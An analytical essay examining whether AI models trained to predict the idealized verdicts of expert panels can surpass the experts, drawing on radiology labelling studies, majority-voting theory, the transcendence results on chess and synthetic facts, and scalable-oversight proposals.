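# Whether predicting the verdicts of idealized experts can take an AI beyond the experts' own ability

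## Expert panels, idealized verdicts and the ceiling in question

Developers train AI systems partly on human judgments. They need hardly any for questions whose answers can be checked directly, such as whether a proof is valid or a program passes its tests. Many other questions have no answer key, such as whether a shadow on a chest X-ray is disease, whether a news summary is balanced, or whether a set of experiments shows that a new AI system is safe. For these, the best available stand-in for the truth is the opinion of experts, who often disagree. One proposal is to train a model to predict what the experts would conclude if they had more time, more information or a fuller discussion, in the hope that the model will do better than the experts did. How far this hope is justified depends on the kind of question and on which of several quite different standards "better than the experts"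 refers to.

Experts can be wrong even when they agree. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, call a task crisp if it has a clear criterion of success and fuzzy if it does not. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. On others, human judgment is systematically flawed, so expert approval is no sign that an answer is correct. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, and a model trained on their verdicts would have learned to accept it too.

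### From an opinion to a label

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how to use expert judgments to build an automated judge, a model that scores other models' outputs, for the quality of AI-written answers about the news. Senior practitioners first judge sample answers and explain their reasoning in interviews. A small group turns the transcripts into written standards. Other experts then apply those standards to a few hundred items, and their labels form a "gold set". Finally, engineers adjust the automated judge until its labels match the gold set about as well as the experts match one another. When two experts disagree on an item, a senior expert decides. If the disagreement is deep, a larger group decides instead, by vote if it cannot agree, so every item ends up with a single label. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that a panel's consensus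 is not objective truth, that an equally qualified panel might have set different targets, and that using one label per item erases ambiguity that may have been meaningful.

A divided panel leaves a choice open, and an example from radiology shows how much that choice matters. In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021) asked nine radiologists to look for six findings on 1,100 chest X-rays. Two separate panels of three read each image. Panel members first read it alone, then discussed it in anonymous written rounds where they saw one another's labels and comments. On one image, two members of a panel called the heart normal in size and the third called it enlarged. The third measured the width of the heart against the width of the chest, and the other two then agreed that it was enlarged.

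The label a model learns from that image depends on how the developer chooses it. If the label comes from one radiologist, it depends on who was on duty. A majority vote gives "normal". According to *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), which treats labelling as an election with annotators as voters, the more common practice is to produce a single "hard" label like this one, often by plurality or majority and sometimes with extra weight for the more reliable voters. A "soft" label would instead record the spread of opinion as two thirds normal and one third enlarged. A developer who wants the verdict after discussion would label the image "enlarged", the opposite of the majority vote.

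*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that where the uncertainty in the data is genuine, the distribution of opinions is the correct target and the majority label is a crude reduction of it. But some disagreement has another cause. The split over the heart lasted only until somebody measured it, so a model that had learned the two-to-one spread would have learned how often radiologists skip the measurement. On another image in the same study, both panels disagreed strongly about edema, fluid in the lungs, and their comments did not settle it. In that case the spread reflects real uncertainty, which a single label would hide. On the day of the first reading, though, the disagreement looks the same on both images, with some readers saying yes and others saying no.

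### The idealized verdict

*Predicting Slow Judgment*, a set of talk slides by Evans, uses h(x; t) for a person's guess about question x after time t, and h\*(x) for the same person's judgment after long deliberation and research, such as five days. The notation extends to a fixed *panel*, the real experts whose judgments supply the training signal. Let V(x; c) be the panel's verdict on question x under conditions c. The *observed verdict* is V(x; c₀), where c₀ is the time, information and discussion the panel actually has. The *idealized verdict* is V(x; c\*), where c\* is a stated set of better conditions. The *predictor* is a model that takes in x and estimates V(x; c\*) without the panel deliberating under those conditions.

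Experts may judge better with more time, more information, discussion and better tools. More time lets a radiologist look twice. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) calls judgments of about thirty seconds or less "fast" and contrasts them with "slow" ones that may draw on reasoning, research, experiments and other people. More information might mean the patient's history or last year's scan. Discussion lets the experts consider one another's reasons. Tools include rulers, laboratory tests and AI assistants, and even a poor assistant may help. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people who questioned an unreliable chatbot scored well above both the chatbot and their own unaided performance. If the idealized panel has AI help, though, the verdict being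 predicted partly depends on the AI. In *Humans Consulting HCH*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (posting as paulfchristiano, 2018) describes a scheme in which a machine predicts the answers of a human who is consulting that same machine.

The panel has to stay the same while the conditions change, but in practice a change of panel is often mistaken for a change of conditions. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) reports on people who label errors in AI-generated medical text. First-pass annotators mostly answered "no error" and agreed with one another on that answer, while the medical experts who adjudicated later mostly found errors. This difference doesn't isolate the effect of better conditions, because the adjudicators were different people and saw a different subset of the items. Likewise, a senior arbiter who overrules two juniors is presumably a better judge, but the arbiter's verdict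 doesn't show what the juniors would have decided under better conditions.

A developer who wants to predict an idealized verdict also needs to specify the conditions in some detail, including whose verdict it is, because two panels can discuss the same case and reach different verdicts. Duggan and colleagues show an X-ray on which some readers saw a pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) and others did not. After discussion, one panel concluded that it was there and the other that it was not. Across the whole study, discussion brought the two panels closer together on edema, where Krippendorff's alpha (a measure of agreement on which 0 means no reliability and 1 means perfect agreement) rose from 0.30 for majority votes to 0.44 after discussion. For lung nodules, it fell from 0.37 to 0.33.

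Evans gives two reasons to aim at considered human judgment rather than simply at the truth. First, some of the judgments people want from machines depend on preferences, so there may be no further fact to aim at. Second, even where there is a fact, the available labels are still expert judgments, some of them wrong. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) describe the same gap in older terms. They argue that ordinary training on human feedback fits a model to its supervisor's immediate and superficial volition, rather than to the "extrapolated volition" one would like it to fit. They take that term from Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 writing.

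### Why predict a verdict that one could obtain

If experts reach a better verdict by discussing a case, it usually makes sense to hold the discussion when there is only one patient. Prediction is useful when there are too many cases to discuss. *Predicting Slow Judgments*, a project page by Ought, the research group that worked with Evans, puts the time needed for one carefully researched label at up to five hours, and modern training sets contain millions of examples.

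Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, trained a model to grade photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. More than 1.6 million training images had grades from ordinary screening and from ophthalmologists working alone. Three retina specialists discussed only 3,737 further images until they all agreed on a grade for each, and the team used this small set to tune the model and choose between designs. Evans and colleagues similarly proposed combining many cheap, quick judgments with a few slow ones. They tested the idea on estimation puzzles and political claims, using a dataset they call seriously limited.

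Speed matters separately from cost. A patient who asks a question at midnight cannot wait for three specialists to finish two rounds of comments. And no amount of money can provide some idealized conditions, such as another fifty years of research before the panel answers.

To learn how idealized verdicts differ from experts' ordinary ones, a model needs some cases that have both. *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions* (2018) uses a collection of retinal images, each with many individual doctors' grades and one grade from a group discussion. This makes it possible to test whether a model's uncertainty is high on the images where discussion overturned the average opinion.

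### Whose ability is the ceiling?

"The experts' ability" can mean at least four things. The retinal study measured how much some of these differ when the task is detecting moderate or worse disease.

| Level | What sets it | Share of cases caught in the study by Krause and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Best single expert | The strongest specialist, working alone | 82.1% (the weakest caught 74.4%) |
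| Panel ceiling | The real panel under its usual conditions, verdicts combined | 88.1%, by majority vote of three |
| Idealized ceiling | The same panel under the stated better conditions | 100%, because the discussed verdict served as the yardstick |
| Anything humans could ever check | Whatever people would come to recognize as correct, given enough time and help | Not measured |

The specialists' discussed verdict scores 100% by definition, so the figures measure how far the specialists fell short of that verdict, but not how far the verdict itself departs from the actual condition of the patient's eye. Discussion clearly corrected some errors of perception: the readers caught specks of dust and lens artifacts that had passed for disease, and tiny lesions that one of them had missed. But the three also agreed on sharper boundaries between grades, which makes verdicts more uniform, though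 it is less clear that it makes them more accurate. From here on, the *panel ceiling* and the *idealized ceiling* are the shares of questions on which V(x; c₀) and V(x; c\*), respectively, give the right answer, whether or not anyone can measure them.

The idealized ceiling requires a panel to arrive at the answer under its stated conditions, whereas the bottom row requires only that the answer be checkable, meaning that people can recognize it as right when they see it, with as much time and help as that takes. For example, mathematicians can follow many proofs that they would never have found.

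Much confusion comes from mixing up these levels. Bowman and colleagues, for instance, design experiments in which the experts' evaluation is an upper bound on the quality of the supervision a model can get, and they hope the resulting methods will one day supervise systems that outperform the best experts. The two statements are compatible only if the bound in the experiment differs from the bound on what humans can oversee. Beating the best single specialist is not very hard, since a majority vote among three specialists already does it. Beating the panel's ceiling is considerably harder. A flawless predictor gives the same answers as the idealized panel and therefore scores exactly the idealized ceiling. It remains to determine on which questions the idealized ceiling is higher than the panel's, and whether anything could get a model past the idealized ceiling, to answers that people could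 check but would not have reached.

### Faster, or right where the panel is wrong

Evans and colleagues suggest that a system making thousands of human-like slow judgments per second could have superhuman capabilities. It would obviously exceed people in speed and volume, since nobody could read every medical scan in a country in one morning, but this doesn't imply that any single reading would be better than a careful human one. In a comment under the post by paulfchristiano, Richard Kennaway argued that a man who consults a perfect simulation of himself only gets the answer he would have reached anyway, though he gets it sooner if the simulation runs faster than he does.

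Whether a predictor is better than the experts or only faster depends on which of their verdicts it is compared with. Suppose a model is given the X-ray with the disputed heart and outputs "enlarged" within a second, because it has learned what radiologists conclude once somebody measures. This is the same answer the panel reaches after its discussion, so by that comparison the model has only saved time. But it differs from the panel's first vote, and is better if the heart really is enlarged. People who disagree about whether such a model surpasses the experts or only imitates them may be comparing the same output with different baselines.

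Showing that a model is right where a panel is wrong requires evidence other than the panel's opinion. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) had such evidence in *Automated detection of radiolucent foreign body aspiration on chest CT*. They collected scans of 14 patients who had inhaled an object that barely shows on a scan and 56 patients who had not. Three thoracic radiologists, who settled their differences by consensus, found 5 of the 14 objects and raised no false alarms. A model found 10 and raised three false alarms. The model was therefore correct on 63 of the 70 patients and the radiologists on 61, which is weak evidence that the model is better in general. The model also wasn't a predictor in the sense above, since it had learned from diagnosed patients at two other hospitals and not from these radiologists' verdicts. But we know that the radiologists missed nine objects, because doctors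 had found them by putting a bronchoscope down the patients' airways.

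## The argument that only checkable answers lift the ceiling

A developer who trains a model on expert opinion usually has no bronchoscopy to settle who was right, and can only hope that a better verdict from the same experts will lie closer to the truth. One argument limits this hope to questions whose answers people could eventually check for themselves. It has three premises:

1. A predictor trained to match the idealized verdict is at best as accurate as that verdict.
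2. The idealized verdict improves on the panel's only where the better conditions let the experts tell a right answer from a wrong one.
3. The idealized experts are still humans, so whatever they can tell apart is something that humans could eventually verify.

A predictor can therefore be more accurate than the panel only on questions whose answers humans could eventually verify. This *eventual verification* requires only that people can recognize a right answer, even if they couldn't find it themselves.

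Suppose a predictor beats the panel on some class of questions. By premise 1, the idealized verdict must beat the panel there too, since the predictor can't be better than what it copies. By premise 2, the experts must then be able to tell right answers from wrong ones under improved conditions. The experts are human, so humans could verify those answers. The argument applies only to classes of questions, because a panel can go from wrong to right on a single question by luck.

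A reader's comment on *AI safety via market making* makes nearly the same argument. The post proposes training one model to predict what a person will believe about a question after hearing all the relevant arguments. A second model keeps producing arguments meant to move the person as far as possible from the current prediction, and training continues until the predictions stop changing. The commenter compared the reach of this scheme to NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, however hard they are to find. In the commenter's view, the predictor arrives at the right answer as long as the second model can find evidence short enough for the person to verify.

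### Why a perfect copy cannot beat the original

Premise 1 is close to arithmetic, since a flawless predictor scores exactly the idealized ceiling. A model that sometimes departs from the target can be right where the target is wrong, but only on questions where the two differ. So for any predictor:

accuracy of the predictor ≤ accuracy of V(x; c\*) + share of questions on which the predictor and V(x; c\*) differ

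The better the training works, the smaller the last term gets. So skill at prediction alone cannot make a model's answers better than those of the experts it predicts.

*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book on AI risk, seems at first to deny that only checkable answers can take an AI beyond human ability. It imagines a model trained to predict which position of Mars the astronomer Tycho Brahe will write down next. Brahe never discovered the law behind the planet's motion, but training would reinforce any part of the model that captured the law, because it improves the predictions. A predictor may therefore come to understand more than the person it predicts.

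That seems right, but premise 1 is about the accuracy of the model's outputs, and a model can contain information that its outputs don't reflect. Brahe's records were measurements, so the real position of Mars largely determined them. But if he misread his instrument one night, a perfect predictor of his records would output the misreading, whatever it had learned about planets. If asked for Brahe's opinion on whether the Earth moves, it would predict "the Earth stands still", because Brahe believed it did. With more years and other people's calculations, he might have changed his mind. A predictor of his idealized verdict would then give a better answer, but the improvement would come from Brahe rather than from the predictor.

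The words "at best" are more open to challenge. A predictor that misses its target might still improve on it. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023) derives five ways an imitator can outdo the people it imitates. The simplest is that a model which learns the average answer leaves out the noise in individual answers. A verdict that a panel has already discussed should contain less of this noise, though probably still some.

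### What better conditions have to do

Under Premise 2, an expert's answers cannot improve merely because time passes. If an expert reliably replaces wrong answers with right ones after a week's study, something in that week must have favored the right answers over the wrong ones, and the expert must have been able to see that it did.

In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), AI safety researchers scored research proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Some disagreements arose because one person had misread a proposal, a mistake people recognize as soon as somebody points to the sentence. Others were about how well a technique would work, which discussion can't settle without an experiment. Discussing the proposals and keeping only the judgments researchers felt strongly confident about raised estimated agreement from 53% to 68%. This figure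 measures how often researchers agree with one another, so it doesn't show how many of the revised judgments were right.

Premise 2 also has some theoretical support. Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment* defines a person's considered judgment as what they would answer after a few days' work, if they could also look up their own considered judgment on any other question while they worked. Such a person could go through every candidate answer, however many there are. To find the best one, they would only need to tell reliably which of two answers is better. Unlimited search therefore helps the idealized expert only as far as they can compare answers reliably. Beyond that point it can do harm because, as the article acknowledges, a search through everything may turn up an answer that is very persuasive and wrong.

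Evans and colleagues collected a little evidence on how much people's judgments improve with extra time. They gave participants 15 seconds for a first guess at puzzles such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms, then up to another minute, then up to three minutes more. For political claims, the limits were somewhat longer and participants could search the web. The slow judgments were significantly more accurate than the fast ones, but by less than the team had expected. A few extra minutes idealizes people only slightly, though, and a week might improve their judgments much more.

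The main objection to premise 2 is that people often get things right by trusting a source they can't check. An accountant who relies on a calculator gets better answers than one who doesn't, without redoing the multiplications. The discussion under *AI safety via market making* considers a human judge who has to total a long list of numbers but can only add two at a time. A commenter held that the judge would need a chain of arguments about as long as the list. The post's author replied that an argument could cite the predictor's own totals for the two halves of the list, leaving the judge one addition to do. If the predictor is right about all shorter lists, it will then be right about this one. The commenter answered that the judge would be trusting outputs they can't verify, and that outside arithmetic there may be no guarantee that each claim rests on smaller and easier ones.

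I would take this objection to be partly about words, were the consequences not so large.

If relying on a trustworthy source counts as telling a right answer from a wrong one, premise 2 holds in a loose sense, and the conclusion covers everything humans could come to trust for good reason. If it doesn't count, premise 2 is false, because verdicts can improve without the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

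### Experts with more time are still people

According to Arbital, a four-year-old's considered judgment about political economy would probably be no better than the child's first reaction. Extra time only helps people who can use it, and some questions may well be as far beyond adult experts as political economy is beyond a four-year-old. This makes premise 3 attractive. The premise rules out "better conditions" that would make the panel more than human, so it is partly a rule about what c\* may contain. It would not apply if the conditions included doubling the experts' intelligence.

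The same page gives reasons to doubt the comparison with the child. Adults, unlike a four-year-old, know to ask how they should approach a question. The child would play terrible chess even with access to its own considered judgment, while an adult with the same access would probably play perfectly. Its author sees a good chance that adult judgment is "universal" in a way that a child's isn't. If so, premise 3 is true but excludes very little, since humans could eventually verify almost any answer that reasoning can reach. Rohin Shah, commenting on *Capability amplification* by paulfchristiano (2019), was similarly optimistic that a human thinking for a long time could reach "superhuman performance" by current standards. Shah's view is compatible with all three premises, because they don't specify how high the ceiling is.

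There are also reasons to expect a lower ceiling. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) is fairly hopeful about evaluating research that people can test by experiment or formal proof. People evaluate conceptual work mainly by thinking about it, which he considers a comparatively weak method. Bowkis and colleagues describe a case where researchers can't safely make the decisive observation. Nobody can safely deploy a very capable AI where it could do serious harm just to see whether it does, so researchers have to measure stand-ins such as honesty. Thinking longer about a stand-in doesn't supply the missing observation.

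### Checkable is necessary, and not enough

The conclusion is that a predictor can beat the panel only on classes of questions whose answers humans could verify. It doesn't follow that the predictor will beat the panel on all of them.

The panel may already be right, in which case there is nothing to gain. The stated conditions may also give the experts too little time. If c\* allows five days and a proof takes a year to check, the idealized verdict is still a guess, even though the proof can eventually be verified. Even with all the time they need, the experts may be persuaded by a wrong argument. The market-making proposal concedes that some incorrect arguments might convince people more than any correct one, even after they have heard every counterargument.

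Finally, the idealized experts may know something that the predictor has no way of knowing. Arbital's example is the weight of Mars, which considered judgment can't determine accurately without evidence. We could define the idealized experts as knowing the result of every possible experiment, but the predictor doesn't have those results, so somebody would still have to run the relevant experiment. Adding information to c\* therefore raises the idealized ceiling in theory but may not improve the predictor's answers.

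### A thousand questions

An invented example shows how the premises work together. Suppose a panel answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions. On 500 it is already right. On another 200 it is right only 30% of the time, but would be right 90% of the time under the better conditions. On 200 more it is also right 30% of the time, but the better conditions change nothing. The experts make a *shared error* on these questions, a mistake that most of them make in the same direction, so voting does not remove it. On the last 100 the panel never settles, and the verdict it ends up with is right half the time.

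| Kind of question | Number | Panel right | Idealized verdict right | Imperfect predictor right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel already right | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Better conditions help | 200 | 60 | 180 | 140 |
| Shared error | 200 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Never settles | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 1,000 | 670 (67%) | 790 (79%) | 750 (75%) |

The panel ceiling is 67% and the idealized ceiling is 79%. The twelve-point difference comes entirely from the 200 questions where better conditions help: 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.12. The predictor in the last column has learned the idealized verdict imperfectly and is right on 70% of those 200 questions. It scores 75% overall, gaining eight of the twelve points. Even a perfect predictor of the idealized verdict would do no better than the panel on the other 800 questions.

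The panel scores 30% both on the questions where better conditions would correct its mistakes and on the questions where its members share an error. A developer who has only the observed verdicts can't tell the two kinds of question apart, so they can't tell how large the possible gain is.

Shared errors of roughly this kind do occur. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) reports on fifteen practitioners with at least two years' experience of A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a web page to different visitors and records which does better. They judged 50 past tests and were right 48.5% of the time, about the rate expected from chance. Their majority vote was right on 24 of the 50, and their high-confidence answers were right 49.3% of the time. Yet they agreed so much that the paper estimates their fifteen opinions carried about as much independent information as two. The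 paper attributes this to a shared folk theory of which pages ought to win.

Nobody in that study tested whether a long discussion would have helped, but it probably wouldn't have helped much, because a page's appearance doesn't determine how visitors will respond to it. Seeing the result of the live test would settle the matter. So the question belongs to the shared-error group if c\* means another day of discussion, and to the group where better conditions help if c\* includes running the test. But in that second case, a predictor that sees only the two pages still has to guess the test's result, like someone guessing the weight of Mars.

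### A gain for a weak model and a cap on a strong one

Whether the idealized verdict is a good training target depends on how well the model would perform without it. A model that would otherwise score 60% gains fifteen points by becoming the imperfect predictor in the table, and it also scores higher than the real panel.

Now take a model that could have scored 95% unaided. It would be right on 950 questions, while the idealized verdict is right on 790. So on at least 160 questions the model is right and the verdict is wrong, and training on the verdict counts each of these correct answers as an error. If the model learns to reproduce the verdict perfectly, its score drops to 79%. It may still have the knowledge behind its better answers, as the model of Brahe would still have the law of planetary motion, but the training rewards it for answering as the panel would.

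Without an answer key this loss is hard to notice, because a model that is better than the experts will disagree with them, and so will a model that is worse. In the A/B tests, a model that predicted every outcome correctly would have agreed with the practitioners' majority only on the 24 tests where the majority was right. Anyone scoring it by agreement with the experts would have concluded that it was guessing. The automated judge in that study declined to answer about half of the items. On the rest, it reached a kappa of 0.31 against real outcomes (0 is chance), with a wide uncertainty range of 0.03 to 0.56. Training the judge to reproduce the practitioners' consensus would presumably have removed whatever edge it had.

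The same ambiguity affects the evaluation by Baig and colleagues. The best model they tested, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' labels on 60% of the pairs of proposals, against an estimated 77% for other researchers. Baig and colleagues conclude that models still trail experts. This is the natural reading, since almost all the models were within two standard deviations of chance, but agreement alone can't establish it and will become weaker evidence for it as models improve.

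*Confirmation bias* (2025) tested ways of assisting people who were consulting a highly accurate AI model. In two studies, the assistance made people no more accurate overall than simply consulting the model. The protocols were simple and the questions had only two possible answers, so more elaborate help might do better. Still, the result fits the example's point that procedures for improving human judgment help less once the model is more accurate than the people using them.

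A model can also be weaker than the idealized verdict on some kinds of question and stronger on others. Imagine a model that gets all 500 easy questions right, 80 of the 200 where better conditions would fix the experts' errors, 160 of the 200 where the experts share an error, and 50 of the last 100. It scores 79%, the same as the idealized verdict. If it learns to match that verdict perfectly, its score stays the same, but it gains 100 right answers where the panel would have improved with time and loses 100 where the panel would have stayed wrong. A developer would want to train on the idealized verdict only for the first kind, which requires knowing in advance where the experts share an error.

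The cap matters most in designs where everything the system does aims at the idealized verdict. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* describes an agent that picks whichever action its operator would, upon reflection, consider best. Such an agent will not take a better action if the operator would reject it even upon reflection. Nothing is lost when the choice depends only on what the operator wants, but a great deal may be lost when there is a fact about which action works. paulfchristiano wants AI systems to improve on human judgment instead of only doing what looks good to humans. He proposes to stop treating any fixed person's verdict as the target and to look for a procedure that repeatedly turns a weaker decision-maker into a stronger one.

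## How a model can beat the experts it imitates

Models that learn only by copying people sometimes outscore everyone they copied. Most of these cases don't refute premise 1, under which a predictor is at best as accurate as the verdict it predicts, because the model has learned from all the experts together but is compared with each one separately. But some of these gains don't require anyone to verify an answer, and one kind can make a model more accurate than the whole panel.

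### Copying a mixture of experts

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, consider k experts who label a collection of questions, with chance deciding which expert labels which question. Let fᵢ(y|x) be the probability that expert i gives answer y to question x. Every answer earns some reward, and an expert's score R(fᵢ) is the average reward on the test questions. *Transcendence* means that the trained model f̂ scores higher than the best single expert whose output it learned to imitate:

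R(f̂) > max(R(f₁), …, R(fₖ))

With unlimited data, a model that imitates perfectly reproduces the mixture of the experts' answers:

f̂(y|x) = (f₁(y|x) + … + fₖ(y|x)) / k

A model that imitates the experts perfectly behaves as if it picked an expert at random for each question and gave that expert's answer. Its score is therefore the average of the experts' scores, which can't be higher than the best expert's score.

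Transcendence becomes possible when the developer changes how answers are drawn from the model. Zhang and colleagues make the probability of answer y proportional to exp(f̂(y|x)/τ), where τ is the temperature. As τ approaches zero, nearly all the probability moves to the answer that was already most likely. On the chest X-ray with the disputed heart, a perfect imitator of the radiologists' first votes answers "enlarged" a third of the time. Near temperature zero, it almost always answers "normal", which is the radiologists' majority vote rather than their verdict after discussion.

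This kind of vote can use more information than a count of each expert's favorite answer. Suppose two chess players face a position with one good move. Each plays it 40% of the time and a particular blunder 60% of the time, and their blunders are different. If you asked for their favorite moves, neither would name the good one. But in an equal mixture of their play, the good move has a probability of 40% and each blunder only 30%, so at a low temperature the model almost always plays the good move.

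Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess games from the website Lichess. They trained small language models to predict the next move from the written record of a game, without telling them the rules or showing them the board. One model saw only games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and another up to 1500. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to three strengths, to get a rating. At a temperature near zero, the models trained on players up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500. They surpassed the players they learned from only at low temperatures, as the proof predicts. The model trained on players up to 1500 did not surpass the players in its data.

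Much of the gain came from avoiding occasional blunders. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 with random mistakes added, but that a player rated 1500 doesn't play like a noisy version of one rated 2000. If so, players rated 1500 mostly share the same gaps in knowledge, which a vote among them can't fill. In line with this, moves varied less in the data from stronger players, though the team could measure this only in positions that many games share, which leaves out most of the middle game.

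### When a vote helps and when it hurts

Under Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority vote is more reliable than the individual voters if they err independently and each is right more often than wrong. As more voters join, the majority becomes more accurate, and its accuracy approaches 100%. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves this for questions with two possible answers.

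Suppose nine independent experts answer a yes-or-no question and each is right 70% of the time. Their majority is right when at least five of them are:

Σ (j = 5 to 9) C(9, j) × 0.7ʲ × 0.3⁹⁻ʲ ≈ 0.90

where C(9, j) is the number of ways to choose j experts out of nine. So the vote adds 20 percentage points. If each expert is right only 40% of the time, the same sum gives about 27%, and a model that had learned to output the majority answer would be 13 points worse than any one of the experts.

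The size of the majority also affects how likely it is to be right. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the probability that a majority is right as 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵈ), where p is each voter's accuracy and d is the majority's margin in votes. With p = 0.7, a five-to-four majority is right 70% of the time, no more often than a single expert, while a unanimous vote of nine is almost certainly right. With p = 0.4, the same unanimous vote is right only about 2.5% of the time. A developer who doesn't know whether the experts do better than chance on some kind of question therefore can't tell whether their agreement is evidence for or against their answer.

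Voting can pick the right answer even when most experts are wrong, provided their errors are spread over many wrong answers. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, built a large network of facts about fictional people, places and organizations. Each simulated expert knew a random 20% of the facts and held a false belief about each of the rest. The team then trained the language model GPT-2 on short texts by 100 such experts. At temperature zero, it completed more than 80% of the facts correctly, but at temperature one its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert. On a typical fact, about 20 of the 100 experts give the right answer and the other 80 scatter their errors over many wrong ones, so the right answer is still the most common. On a yes-or-no question, those 80 would all give the same wrong answer and outvote the 20.

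The simulated experts made their mistakes independently, which real experts often don't. To see the effect, suppose that nine experts still average 70%, but each is right 90% of the time on 600 ordinary questions and 40% of the time on 400 misleading ones.

| Kind of question | Number | One expert right | Majority of nine right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 600 | 540 | 599 |
| Misleading | 400 | 160 | 107 |
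| Total | 1,000 | 700 (70%) | 706 (71%) |

The vote removes nearly all the errors on the ordinary questions but adds almost as many on the misleading ones, so its advantage shrinks from 20 points to less than one, even though no individual expert has become worse.

Something similar happens with panels of AI models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items and the best single model on 71.8%. With independent errors, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. Kohli estimates the number of independent votes that a panel is worth as

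k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Here φ was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. However many judges with the same correlation one added, the figure would never exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong together on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Cleverer ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, even when Kohli gave them access to the right answers.

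Human annotators did better on this measure, with 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on Kohli's three main datasets. However, the "right" answer on each item was the one that most of 100 annotators had chosen, so the comparison can't detect a mistake that most people make, and it would count a model that avoided the mistake as wrong.

*Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) reviews the theory of correlated votes. When votes are strongly and positively correlated, majority accuracy may never approach certainty, however many voters join. Groups that tend to err in opposite directions can make a majority more accurate even if some of their members are poorly informed. A panel of a few experts with different training may therefore be more useful than a panel of many experts from the same school.

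### A model of one judge

A model can beat an expert even when it copies only that expert. Zhang and colleagues prove this for an expert who sometimes answers at random and otherwise gives the best answer. Psychologists had found a similar effect decades earlier, using only weighted sums.

In *Man versus Model of Man* (1970), Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who had judged from personality-test scores whether each of 861 psychiatric patients was psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he fitted a linear formula that predicted the clinician's judgments from the scores. He did not use the patients' actual diagnoses to fit the formulas, yet the formulas usually matched those diagnoses better than the clinicians did. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes reports average correlations with the diagnosis of 0.28 for the clinicians and 0.31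 for the formulas. Dawes also found a similar difference in admissions to a graduate program at the University of Oregon. The admissions committee's ratings of applicants correlated 0.19 with the faculty's later ratings of the same students, and a formula that imitated the committee reached 0.25.

A formula always gives the same answer for the same scores, but a clinician who is tired or distracted may not. Imitation therefore removes the inconsistency but keeps any mistake the clinician makes every time, such as giving one test too much weight. Dawes's figures suggest that these consistent mistakes mattered more than the inconsistency. A formula fitted to the actual diagnoses reached 0.46, far above the formulas fitted to the clinicians. Formulas with random weights, which shared with the judges only the direction in which each score should count, reached 0.30 on the clinicians' task, about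 the same as the models of the clinicians, and 0.39 on the committee's task, better than the model of the committee. The models of judges therefore seem to have gained little from the judges' expertise in weighing the evidence.

Idealized verdicts can be noisy too, as when two panels disagreed about a pneumothorax after discussion, so premise 1 needs a small correction. If V(x; c\*) means the outcome of one particular deliberation, a predictor could outscore it by giving the verdict that such deliberations would reach most often. If V(x; c\*) already means the most frequent verdict, no noise remains and the premise stands.

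### Copying the expert who knows

Zhang and colleagues assume that every expert is equally likely to label every question. In ordinary writing, though, lawyers write about law more often than cryptographers do, so a text about law probably comes from somebody who knows the subject. Abreu and colleagues call the gain from imitating such texts *skill selection*, as distinct from *skill denoising*, the gain from a vote.

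A heart specialist might be right on 90% of heart images and 50% of lung images, and a lung specialist might have the opposite strengths. If the two kinds of image are equally common, each specialist scores 70%. A perfect imitator also scores 70% if the specialists divide the images at random. But if each specialist labels 90% of the images in their own field and 10% of the others, the imitator scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 86%, even at ordinary temperature. For two experts, Abreu and colleagues prove that a perfect imitator at ordinary temperature can beat both only if, on average, the expert who is better on a question is also more likely to label it.

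In the experiments, simulated experts knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, mostly in a few clusters, and wrote more often about the clusters they knew. When there were enough experts and they kept closely to their own subjects, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect. This works even when people outside a subject share a misconception about it, as long as they rarely write about it. A developer who has every panel member label every item loses this advantage.

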